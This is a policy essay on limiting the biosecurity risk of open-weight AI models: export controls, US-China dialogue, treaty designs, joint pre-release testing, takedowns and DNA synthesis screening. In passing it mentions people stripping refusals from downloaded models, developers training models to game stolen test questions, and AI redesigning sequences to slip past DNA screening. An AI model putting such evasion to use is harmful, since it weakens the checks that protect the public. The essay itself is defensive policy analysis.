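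A general language model is harder to list, because the controls apply to technology specific to a listed item, and virology is a tiny part of the knowledge in such a model. The exemptions are a bigger obstacle. Both groups exempt basic scientific research and anything "in the public domain", which means technology or software available without restrictions on passing it on. Weights that anyone may copy appear to meet this definition, so the lists could stop controlling a model once its developer releases the weights publicly.

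### The H5N1 precedent

The exemption for public information leaves open whether a government can demand a licence to publish information. In 2012, the Dutch government demanded an export licence from a team that wanted to publish in *Science* how it had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. The government relied on the European regulation that puts the Australia Group's list into law. The team's leader, the virologist Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, objected but applied. The government granted the licence in April, and the paper appeared in June.

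Erasmus challenged the demand in court. In 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government. It reasoned that the methods were new and therefore not yet in the public domain, and that the work was too practical to count as basic research. An appeals court set the judgment aside on procedural grounds in 2015, without deciding whether publishing is an export.

The Dutch argument fits AI models well. Weights are not public until somebody uploads them, so a government could treat the upload as an export to the whole world and require a licence first. It would only have to add the weights to its export control list and be willing to enforce the rule, which would not require a new treaty.

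The case also shows the limits of one country acting alone. Fouchier had already described the result at a conference in Malta in 2011, so the Dutch government intervened late. A second team, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, published similar research in *Nature* a month before Fouchier's paper, and the US government did not require an export licence. US export rules treat a manuscript as published once its author submits it intending to make it public. The same research could therefore need a licence in Rotterdam but not in Wisconsin, and a company could exploit a similar difference when choosing where to upload a model.

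H5N1 was also on the control list by name. To apply the precedent to language models, a government would first have to define which models it meant, and that requires a release threshold.

### American law and the bills in Congress

In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence to export Anthropic's hosted models Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers and foreign users received only answers, so the department was treating access to a model as an export. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the move as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

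Export licensing suits published weights less well. An applicant normally names a recipient and a destination, and officials judge whether either is dangerous, but a developer that publishes weights has no recipient to name. Published software is also mostly outside American export law. Gomes notes that a January 2025 rule, which first put export controls on the weights of some closed models, excluded models with public weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule a few months later.

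Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For model weights, the last chokepoint is just before upload. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would leak, and recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risk. This approach is close to a release threshold, and it avoids the hopeless task of keeping a public file away from particular countries.

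Badly designed controls can also do harm. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that regulations meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be making such weapons more likely. Such regulations could, for example, hinder safety testing. If a model's answers about a listed pathogen count as controlled technology, an American tester might need a licence to show them to a foreign colleague or to another government's testing institute. An international rule would depend on such exchanges, so it should exempt official safety testing.

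Congress has not passed a law that would fill the gap. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block individual models but would set no binding federal safety standards for developers in general. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

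A biosecurity rule for open weights most needs to require approval before release, as in Schiff's bill. Liability is a weaker tool because, although a company that published a model could owe damages after an attack, the victims would have to link the attack to an altered copy that someone ran in private, and the damage could far exceed what the company could pay.

### The European Union's AI Act

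The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties, such as writing technical documentation for regulators, unless the model is capable enough to pose systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Developers of models that pose systemic risk, whether open or hosted, must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties also apply to foreign companies that offer models in the EU.

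Under the EU AI Act, developers assess their own models and can release them without a licence. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal works for a hosted model but not for weights that people have already downloaded. European law imposes the right duties for the largest open models, but much of its enforcement power applies only after release, when it is too late to be effective.

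### China's draft export controls

Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights whenever it chose, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. But in mid-2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers for open-source AI. Developers would only have to register basic tools, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or within China.

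On 16 October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not their use through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

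China's draft is nearly the reverse of American practice. In June the US government controlled foreigners' access to hosted models, but US export law mostly doesn't cover published ones. The draft would not control hosted access, but it would require licences for at least some open-source releases. A simplified licence might be a formality, and the draft's aims are much wider than biosecurity, although the commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of them. Still, the draft would give China an official procedure to which it could add a biological safety test.

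### What each side gains from open models

A government will accept a limit more readily if it can keep most of what it gets from open models. Webster lists several benefits for China. Open releases showed that Chinese companies were closer to the leaders than many people had thought, and they have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. They may also bring customers to Chinese cloud services, and investment and talent to start-ups. Chinese companies have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models, but people who download a model can run it on chips the companies don't have to supply. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies to lower their prices.

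Open models are also useful in diplomacy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged openness but also called for AI to be safe and controllable. Webster reads this as an unresolved tension between development and security, not an unconditional endorsement of open weights.

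China would probably want access to foreign markets for its models in return for accepting a limit. American officials have threatened to restrict Chinese open models because they suspect the developers of copying American ones through distillation. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "open source is not open season on American IP", and Lawfare reports that he has described sanctions as "on the table". The US government could offer not to restrict Chinese models on biosecurity grounds if they pass an agreed test. China would surely like looser chip controls too, but the controls serve other American aims, and Washington tightened them three days before the two presidents met in November.

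The United States gains less from its own open models at the moment, since its leading companies offer their best models only as hosted services, but it still has a strategic interest in them. Another Just Security essay argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a frontier model and will build on open ones, so shutting down American open-weight development would push them towards Chinese models. American companies that make chips or sell cloud services also profit when people run open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. In a deal, Washington would mainly want Chinese developers to follow the same rule, because a limit on American companies alone would achieve little.

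Europe has few leading developers and buys much of its AI from American companies. Open models let European companies and public bodies run AI on their own machines, and France's Mistral releases open models of its own. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe governments "from Brussels to Beijing" as promoting open AI. The EU would be the easiest of the large powers to bring into an agreement, because its law already imposes duties on developers of the most capable open models. It would want to help set the tests, so that American and Chinese officials did not settle them in private.

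Countries without leading developers depend most on open models, because they can adapt and keep models they could not train themselves. They might ask for a promise like Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which gives states that renounced these weapons a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. A release rule could similarly promise filtered models, hosted access to restricted ones, and money for disease surveillance and DNA screening.

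How much a government would demand also depends on how much harm it expects. Suppose a country gains 10 units of influence and business if it alone publishes a dangerous model, and 3 if its rival publishes one too. Suppose also that the first release harms both countries equally and the second adds no harm.

| What happens | Result for the country if the harm is 6 | Result if the harm is 12 |
|---|---|---|
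| Neither publishes | 0 | 0 |
| It publishes, its rival doesn't | 4 | −2 |
| Its rival publishes, it doesn't | −6 | −12 |
| Both publish | −3 | −9 |

If the harm is 6, each country does better by publishing, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither published. Promises alone would not hold, so the rule would need penalties or rewards. If the harm is 12, a country prefers not to publish as long as it trusts its rival to do the same, so the rule mainly has to create that trust.

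The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why shared evidence matters so much in a negotiation. Governments convinced of a serious danger would need less persuading to keep the agreement. If their tests kept finding little uplift, they would be right to want more in return, or no rule at all. A narrow rule also sacrifices less. A developer that filters out virology data and still publishes the model keeps most of the 10 units, although a determined attacker could restore some of the missing knowledge.

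### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI but have not discussed any such limit in public. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Analysts had named AI-designed biological weapons among the two leaders' shared concerns.

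Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session of the dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States. Beforehand, Bessent told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that the discussions should cover "both open and closed weight models". His statement is the clearest public sign that open weights have been on the agenda.

Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced a formal agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments established a dialogue on risks and benefits, promised another exchange by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *US and China agree a super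 intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. If those methods included tests for biological risks, the two countries would be working on the technical basis for a release threshold.

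The published result of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November was more limited. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed the technology. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

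The most specific outcome was that the presidents agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned open-weight models or biology, and by early December neither government had announced an agreement on testing models before release. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

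An incident channel would help after a dangerous release or a suspected attack, but it would do nothing to prevent either. Gilad Abiri makes this point in a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), and argues that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

### Proposals for a shared rule

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes technical talks on a short list of dangers, including models that make biological weapons easier to create or use. Each side would share the tests and safeguards it has developed. Talks on regulation or export controls would be separate, so that a dispute over chips could not stop the exchange of safety methods. The proposal would not restrict any model releases, but it is modest enough for both governments to accept now, and it would produce the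 evidence that any later limit would need.

Goldsmith concentrates on open models and biology. He wants the United States to improve its intelligence on biological threats, including by monitoring online forums for people who collaborate on harmful biological models. He says it shouldn't rule out exchanging intelligence with China, and he also proposes common standards for screening laboratories that might make dangerous agents. These measures would still be useful against models that are already public, which a release rule can't affect. But someone running a downloaded model privately leaves little for an intelligence agency to find, so these measures can't replace a decision made before release.

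The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly created in 2025, has called for shared thresholds. The panel can advise governments but cannot bind them. Its support would still help win over countries that would distrust a threshold written only by the United States and China.

None of these proposals is a complete rule, but a workable one could be built from them in stages. The United States and China would first agree on a biological test and a fixed limit, and each would promise that no developer under its control would publish the weights of a model that exceeded the limit. China could enforce the promise through its new licences for open-source exports. The EU could join by requiring the same test under its AI Act. The United States would have the most work to do, because it would need a law like Schiff's bill.

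The two governments could pass matching laws of this kind without a treaty, but the laws would not yet be a binding international rule, because either government could change its own law without breaking an obligation to the other. To bind themselves, they would need a formal agreement. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make some binding agreements without the Senate, but a successor could abandon them more easily. Once the agreement had worked for a while, its parties could ask the Security Council or the members of the Biological Weapons Convention to extend it to other states.

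A release rule could borrow from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty each time. They restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries more time to comply, and later set up a fund to pay their costs. A release rule could put its threshold in an annex that technical experts revise, and reserve some benefits, such as access to the most capable hosted biological tools, for countries that join. The comparison is limited because a few companies made the chemicals and soon had substitutes to sell, and because model weights, unlike chemicals, can be copied over the internet.

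### Objections to a binding rule

Critics fear that a rule would entrench the leading companies, which sell hosted models, can afford expensive tests and would lose little if their open competitors had to restrict their releases. The suspicion has some basis. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies to Dean Ball of OpenAI, who argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. That argument is commercial and should carry no weight in the design of a biosecurity rule.

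The remedy is a narrow rule that applies only to models with dangerous biological abilities, including hosted models that customers can fine-tune. Public bodies should pay to test small developers' models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but opposes exempting them from the duty to reduce risk. A test that most open models pass would give incumbents little advantage, but if it began to exclude models on vague grounds, critics would be right that it favors incumbents.

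The objection about unequal access is harder to answer. Under a strict rule, a few countries would have the most capable biological models and everyone else would need permission to use them. Many governments have the same complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their weapons and promises the rest help with peaceful uses. A promise of hosted access has also been worth less since June 2026, when one American order cut off every foreign user of two models. Countries that depend on hosted access would need a binding guarantee, with narrow grounds for suspending access and preferably providers in more than one country. Without that guarantee, they would have good reason to prefer weights they can keep.

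Treaties are also slow. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, and talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after six years. Open-weight models are only months behind the best hosted ones. A treaty that took five years to negotiate would probably be finished after the abilities that prompted it were publicly available.

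Some treaties take effect faster. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. Even that would be too slow for a capability that hosted models already have, so matched national laws should come first. A treaty would still be useful for later, more dangerous capabilities, such as designing new biological agents, provided its threshold is easy to update.

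The last objection is that publishing weights is expression, so requiring a licence to publish them is censorship. In 1999 an American appeals court held that the government's licensing of encryption source code violated the First Amendment, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Weights are less like speech than source code is, because people can't read them, but they carry information and researchers exchange them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

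American courts defined such protections in film censorship cases. The government has to decide quickly, go to court promptly if it wants to stop publication, and prove its case there. These requirements are in tension with the view that developers should have to prove their models safe. A rule could reconcile the two by making the developer hand over the weights and test results, then giving the regulator a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to show that the model exceeds the biological limit. If the regulator did not show this in time, the developer could publish.

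The danger of censorship is greater in countries where courts don't check the government. Chinese models already have some political restrictions built into their weights, as Webster notes. An international rule that gave officials a general power to approve models could lend legitimacy to more such restrictions. Under the agreement, officials should therefore be able to refuse a model only if it fails a biological test. Governments could still censor models under their own laws, but they could not cite the agreement as their reason.

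## Checking compliance and responding after a dangerous release

Any government that agrees to a release rule will want to know whether the others are following it. Weights are published openly, so anyone who watches the main hosting sites will soon notice a new model. It is much harder to check a model before release, when other governments have to decide whether to believe a developer's claim that it is under the threshold.

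Even so, a release rule is easier to police than most arms control agreements. It lets countries build and own dangerous models, so inspectors don't have to search for secret data centres. Once the weights are public, every party can download them and repeat the test. If a government had knowingly passed a dangerous model, the others would probably find out within weeks. That would be too late to stop the release, but the risk of being found out gives each government a reason to test honestly.

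### Joint testing before release

The British and American institutes have already tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, together through a hosted service. Under a release rule, outside testers would need the full weights, not just hosted access. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI, the American institute, also evaluate biological AI tools, with help from the international network of AI safety institutes.

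A joint test could work as follows. The developer gives the finished weights to the institute in its own country, which records their hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters even one number. Testers from a second country visit, bring their own test questions, and work on computers with no internet connection. Both teams fine-tune the model as an attacker would, then report only whether it is under the limit. When the developer publishes the weights, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the file is the one the institutes tested.

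If the model passes, the developer has revealed little, because it was about to release the weights publicly. If it fails, foreign officials have handled a valuable and dangerous file, which is a good reason to keep the weights in the host country throughout. The officials also need to protect their test questions, which show what their government fears. A host that kept a copy of the questions could train its next model to do badly on them. Both sides would therefore want to watch the computers being wiped.

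Special hardware might eventually reduce the need for trust. Gomes describes trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing what it does. Most of them still depend on ordinary processors, and in one set of tests AI chips ran the models about 12 times as fast. For the largest models, visiting testers are more practical for now.

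The institutes will sometimes disagree. Suppose each one misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If either of two institutes can block a release, only 4% of dangerous models get through, but 19% of safe ones fail. A majority vote among three would wrongly fail about 3% of safe models and let through about 10% of dangerous ones. The stricter rule catches more dangerous models, which matters because nobody can recall published weights, but it would give each government a veto over a rival's products. One compromise is to let either institute delay a release until a third has repeated the test.

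Gomes would go further and create a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA keeps accounts of the material, uses seals and cameras, and carries out scheduled inspections, adding special ones when it lacks sufficient information. The AI equivalent would record how much computing power each developer used, the model's size and whether it went through safety tests. Missing reports or unexplained computing would lead to closer scrutiny. This system could expose an undeclared training run, but it would not measure a model's virology capabilities, so it could only supplement the tests. Gomes also acknowledges that checking such records at scale without exposing company secrets is still a research problem.

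### Leaks, theft and anonymous uploads

A dangerous model may appear online even though its developer never published it. An employee could have leaked it, or a foreign intelligence service could have stolen it. A government that wanted the model public could also arrange an anonymous upload and blame thieves.

If an institute recorded a model's hash during testing, it can identify an unaltered copy with near certainty. To trace altered copies, researchers can try to infer which model a copy descends from, and developers can hide identifying marks in the weights. Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat both methods with some effort. Even a certain match identifies only the model, not the person who uploaded it.

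Blame is also hard to assign when several people contributed. A developer in one country might publish a model that passed every test, a team in a second country might train it on dangerous data, and someone in a third might post the result. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often go through many such stages across several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to say who is accountable.

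A rule would be easier to enforce if it didn't depend on proving intent. Governments could promise to make developers secure any model above the threshold, to report a theft within a few days, and to prosecute people on their territory who publish the weights of such a model. A country that suffered a theft would still be in compliance if it warned the others in time. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September could carry these warnings, if the two governments define an incident broadly enough.

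### What a takedown can achieve

The first step after a dangerous release is to ask the main hosting platforms, Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese site ModelScope, to remove the file. They can delete a model quickly and use its hash to block exact copies. Speed matters because models can spread fast. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, or about 100,000 times a day. If a dangerous model were as popular and the platform took three days to remove it, it would already have been downloaded about 300,000 times. Many of those downloads would be automatic or repeated, but anyone who had a copy could post the file again.

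Altered copies are harder to block because any change to the weights changes the hash. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 model pages on Hugging Face and found a growing number of models that people had modified to bypass their safeguards. To remove every version of a dangerous model, a platform would have to test uploads or trace which models they were derived from, as well as match files.

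The next step is to pursue mirrors (copies on other sites) and file-sharing networks, but past takedowns have left copies in circulation. In May 2013 the US State Department ordered Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, to take down its plans for a 3D-printed pistol. The group complied, but people had downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times in two days, and copies remained on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. When Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, the company sent takedown notices, but the weights kept circulating through BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another.

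Even a willing platform that automatically detects copies of a file misses many of them. After the Christchurch mosque attack in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the gunman's video in 24 hours. It blocked about 1.2 million of them during upload, so some 300,000 reached the site before being removed.

Large models are harder to share than videos. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter is a terabyte in size and would take about 22 hours to download over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A ten-gigabyte biological tool would take less than 15 minutes. Takedowns should therefore slow the spread of the largest language models more than that of biological tools.

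Cloud providers could act next by checking customers' identities and refusing to run weights on a shared list, since most people who obtain a very large model have to rent computers to run it. But providers can't always see what a customer has loaded, and many legitimate customers rent private machines to keep their data confidential. These measures also wouldn't affect models that run at home. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed versions of open-weight models on consumer hardware.

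Sanctions on the developer can't affect existing copies, but they may deter the next release. Suppose a company expects to gain $100 million by publishing a dangerous model. If it is certain to be identified, any penalty above $100 million makes the release unprofitable. If an anonymous upload cut the chance of identification to one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion. But a company that hides its role gives up most of the customers and prestige it hoped to gain, so commercial developers have little reason to release models anonymously. Sanctions are weaker against a group with no foreign business or a company whose government protects it.

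Gomes proposes penalties that increase with the seriousness of the breach. A developer would first have to correct the problem under closer monitoring, then lose its certification, and finally be referred to an international body whose members could coordinate export controls. The bar for starting this process should also be high. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a proposal for American policy on open-weight models, would apply most of its measures only if the government found the risk unacceptable, for instance after standard capability tests. Under an international rule, joint testers should make that finding, since either side in a trade dispute would be tempted to make it alone.

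Governments should warn DNA suppliers, laboratories and health agencies about what the model can do without waiting for takedowns or sanctions, because these organisations' defences still work after thousands of people have a copy.

### DNA synthesis screening

Companies sell made-to-order DNA, which researchers use for work such as gene therapy and vaccine design. To screen an order, the supplier compares each sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Washington think tank IFP. They and their research partners assessed more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as screening DNA orders. Almost every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and a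 supplier can tell much more about a buyer's purpose from a DNA order than from an order for pipettes.

The market for long pieces of DNA is also fairly concentrated. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Compulsory screening in those three places would cover about 70% of these suppliers. Coverage today is poor. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have a screening system that outsiders can identify. The higher total is plausible because many more companies make short pieces than whole genes.

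IFP argues that screening can work without covering every supplier, and wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030. In its model of an attacker's choices, screening has almost no benefit at low coverage, but the benefit grows quickly once more than 50–60% of suppliers screen. A simpler calculation, which assumes that an attacker picks suppliers at random and that those that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders, shows why it matters what happens after a supplier flags an order.

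| Share of suppliers that screen | Attacker's chance of success if one flagged order leads to arrest | Chance if the attacker can try five times |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 55% | 98% |
| 80% | 28% | 81% |
| 100% | 10% | 41% |

At 80% coverage, screening that only refuses orders barely hinders persistent attackers, while screening that leads to an arrest stops almost three in four of them. Suppliers therefore have to keep records and report suspicious orders, as well as reject them. One careless DNA supplier also does less damage than one careless AI developer, because each DNA buyer has to place an order and risk exposure, whereas anyone can use a model's weights once they are released.

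The model assumes that attackers can't tell which suppliers screen, so IFP opposes publishing a list. But other countries can't verify compliance if nobody discloses it. Confidential audits would be a reasonable compromise. They are needed anyway because, according to IFP, independent tests found that some companies screened badly after declaring that they screened.

On 5 November 2026 the US government replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Recipients who break the rules can lose funding for up to five years.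 The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. They must refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The largest gap is privately funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026) cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays further criticisms from a report in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about buyers splitting orders among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules apply to new benchtop machines but not to the many already in use, which manufacturers are only encouraged to buy back. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change real progress but doubts that NIST, which must write the standards and test the screening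 programs, will get enough money.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to private buyers. The EU, Britain and New Zealand are also working on screening requirements. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) observe in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may have some effect abroad in the meantime, because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP knows of a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool for this reason.

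AI could weaken screening by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles anything on the list. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs that their makers had updated to catch such redesigns. Two reliably detected redesigned sequences in fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the others. Screening is therefore holding up for now, but its makers will have to keep updating it as biological AI tools improve.

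### Checks on customers and laboratories

Free software can check a sequence at little cost. Checking a customer costs more because somebody has to look up the person's employer, publications and any sanctions. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer, with accuracy at least as good as a human reviewer's. For a new customer's first order of $70, the cost of the check would fall from 20% of the price to under 2%. A shared credential would save more because researchers could prove their identity once instead of to every supplier.

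Oversight of private laboratories is weaker. In January 2026, police and the FBI raided a house in Las Vegas and found refrigerators, laboratory equipment and bottles of unknown liquids. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* reports that the site was connected to an illegal laboratory with thousands of vials of biological material, found three years earlier in Reedley, California. Officials had known of a possible Las Vegas connection since 2023, but they found the second site only after a separate tip. The case shows how long an unlicensed laboratory can go unnoticed, although it doesn't show that anybody was making a weapon or that AI was involved.

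A proposal from Harvard's Belfer Center would require a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment, with approval before purchase and a record of every later transfer. This would help most against people starting without equipment, and less against staff in existing laboratories, who already have it. IFP also wants better controls on collections of live pathogens, since someone with a live sample doesn't need to build a virus from ordered DNA.

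### Detecting and surviving an outbreak

If prevention fails, early detection limits the damage. Suppose infections double every three days. Finding the outbreak two weeks sooner means health agencies face about one twenty-fifth as many cases when they start to respond.

Ordinary testing looks for diseases that doctors already suspect, so it could miss a new or altered pathogen. SecureBio reads the genetic material in sewage to look for anything unusual. SecureBio (2025) reported in November that it was sampling wastewater at 31 sites in 19 American cities and collecting 300 to 800 nasal swabs a week in Boston. This is a useful start, but it leaves out most cities and can detect a pathogen only after people are infected. The Belfer Center proposal would create a national system combining wastewater, air, genetic and hospital data.

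Vaccines and protective equipment take longest to reach everyone. IFP calls the COVID-19 vaccine rollout the fastest in history, yet poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Governments can stockpile masks and respirators before they know what the pathogen is, so these would be a more useful purchase than vaccines for the first months of an outbreak. Gronvall sees DNA screening as only one measure among many and would put more money into vaccines and hospital readiness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

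### Whether to govern hardware and DNA instead of weights

Because takedowns work so badly, several writers would put the main controls somewhere other than the weights. Gomes prefers controlling computer chips, because advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, whereas anyone can copy a file. American export limits on encryption software failed in the 1990s because people copied the code, which supports the comparison.

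Gomes favours a design called FlexHEG, which would add a tamper-proof casing and a small supervising processor to each AI chip. The first rules would require the chips to log large training runs, restrict the most capable models to approved installations, and check in regularly with an authority. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its abilities.

These rules are poorly suited to the biosecurity problem. Removing a model's refusals takes too little computing power to show up in a log of large training runs. Tying the most capable models to approved installations would also restrict open weights, because people could no longer download those models and run them wherever they liked.

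Older chips are another difficulty because they lack the controls and would remain usable until they wore out. Gomes correctly argues that their share of the total will shrink as new ones arrive. If the world's stock doubled every year and every new chip had the controls, the uncontrolled share would fall to an eighth in three years. But an attacker needs only a certain number of chips, however small a share of the world's supply they are. Governments could also abuse the power to switch chips off remotely. Gomes wants several parties to approve any shutdown, with public logs and rules that expire unless governments renew them. Hardware controls might still help to verify what large developers do, but they are unlikely to stop a small group that already has the weights.

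The argument for DNA screening is much stronger. Screening works against attackers whether they use a model that is already public, a stolen one or no AI. It also costs little, and a British analysis cited by IFP estimated that compulsory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent. A government with limited time and money should therefore pass a universal screening law before it negotiates a release rule. It could do so without first settling how dangerous open-weight models are.

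Screening can't fully replace a release rule. It does nothing about live pathogens, it misses dangerous sequences it doesn't recognise, and the new American system won't be fully in force until October 2027. If screening stopped 70% of attackers and a release rule independently kept half of all attackers from getting useful help, 15% would get past both, compared with 30% for screening alone. The real gain would be smaller, because skilled attackers are more likely to evade both.

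A model that can redesign sequences to get past screening weakens the defence that governments would rely on after a dangerous release. The open-weight models tested in November 2026 already partly succeeded at a task that involved getting past screening. Joint testers should measure this ability separately and set a stricter limit for it than for general knowledge of biology, because screening offers less protection if they misjudge it.
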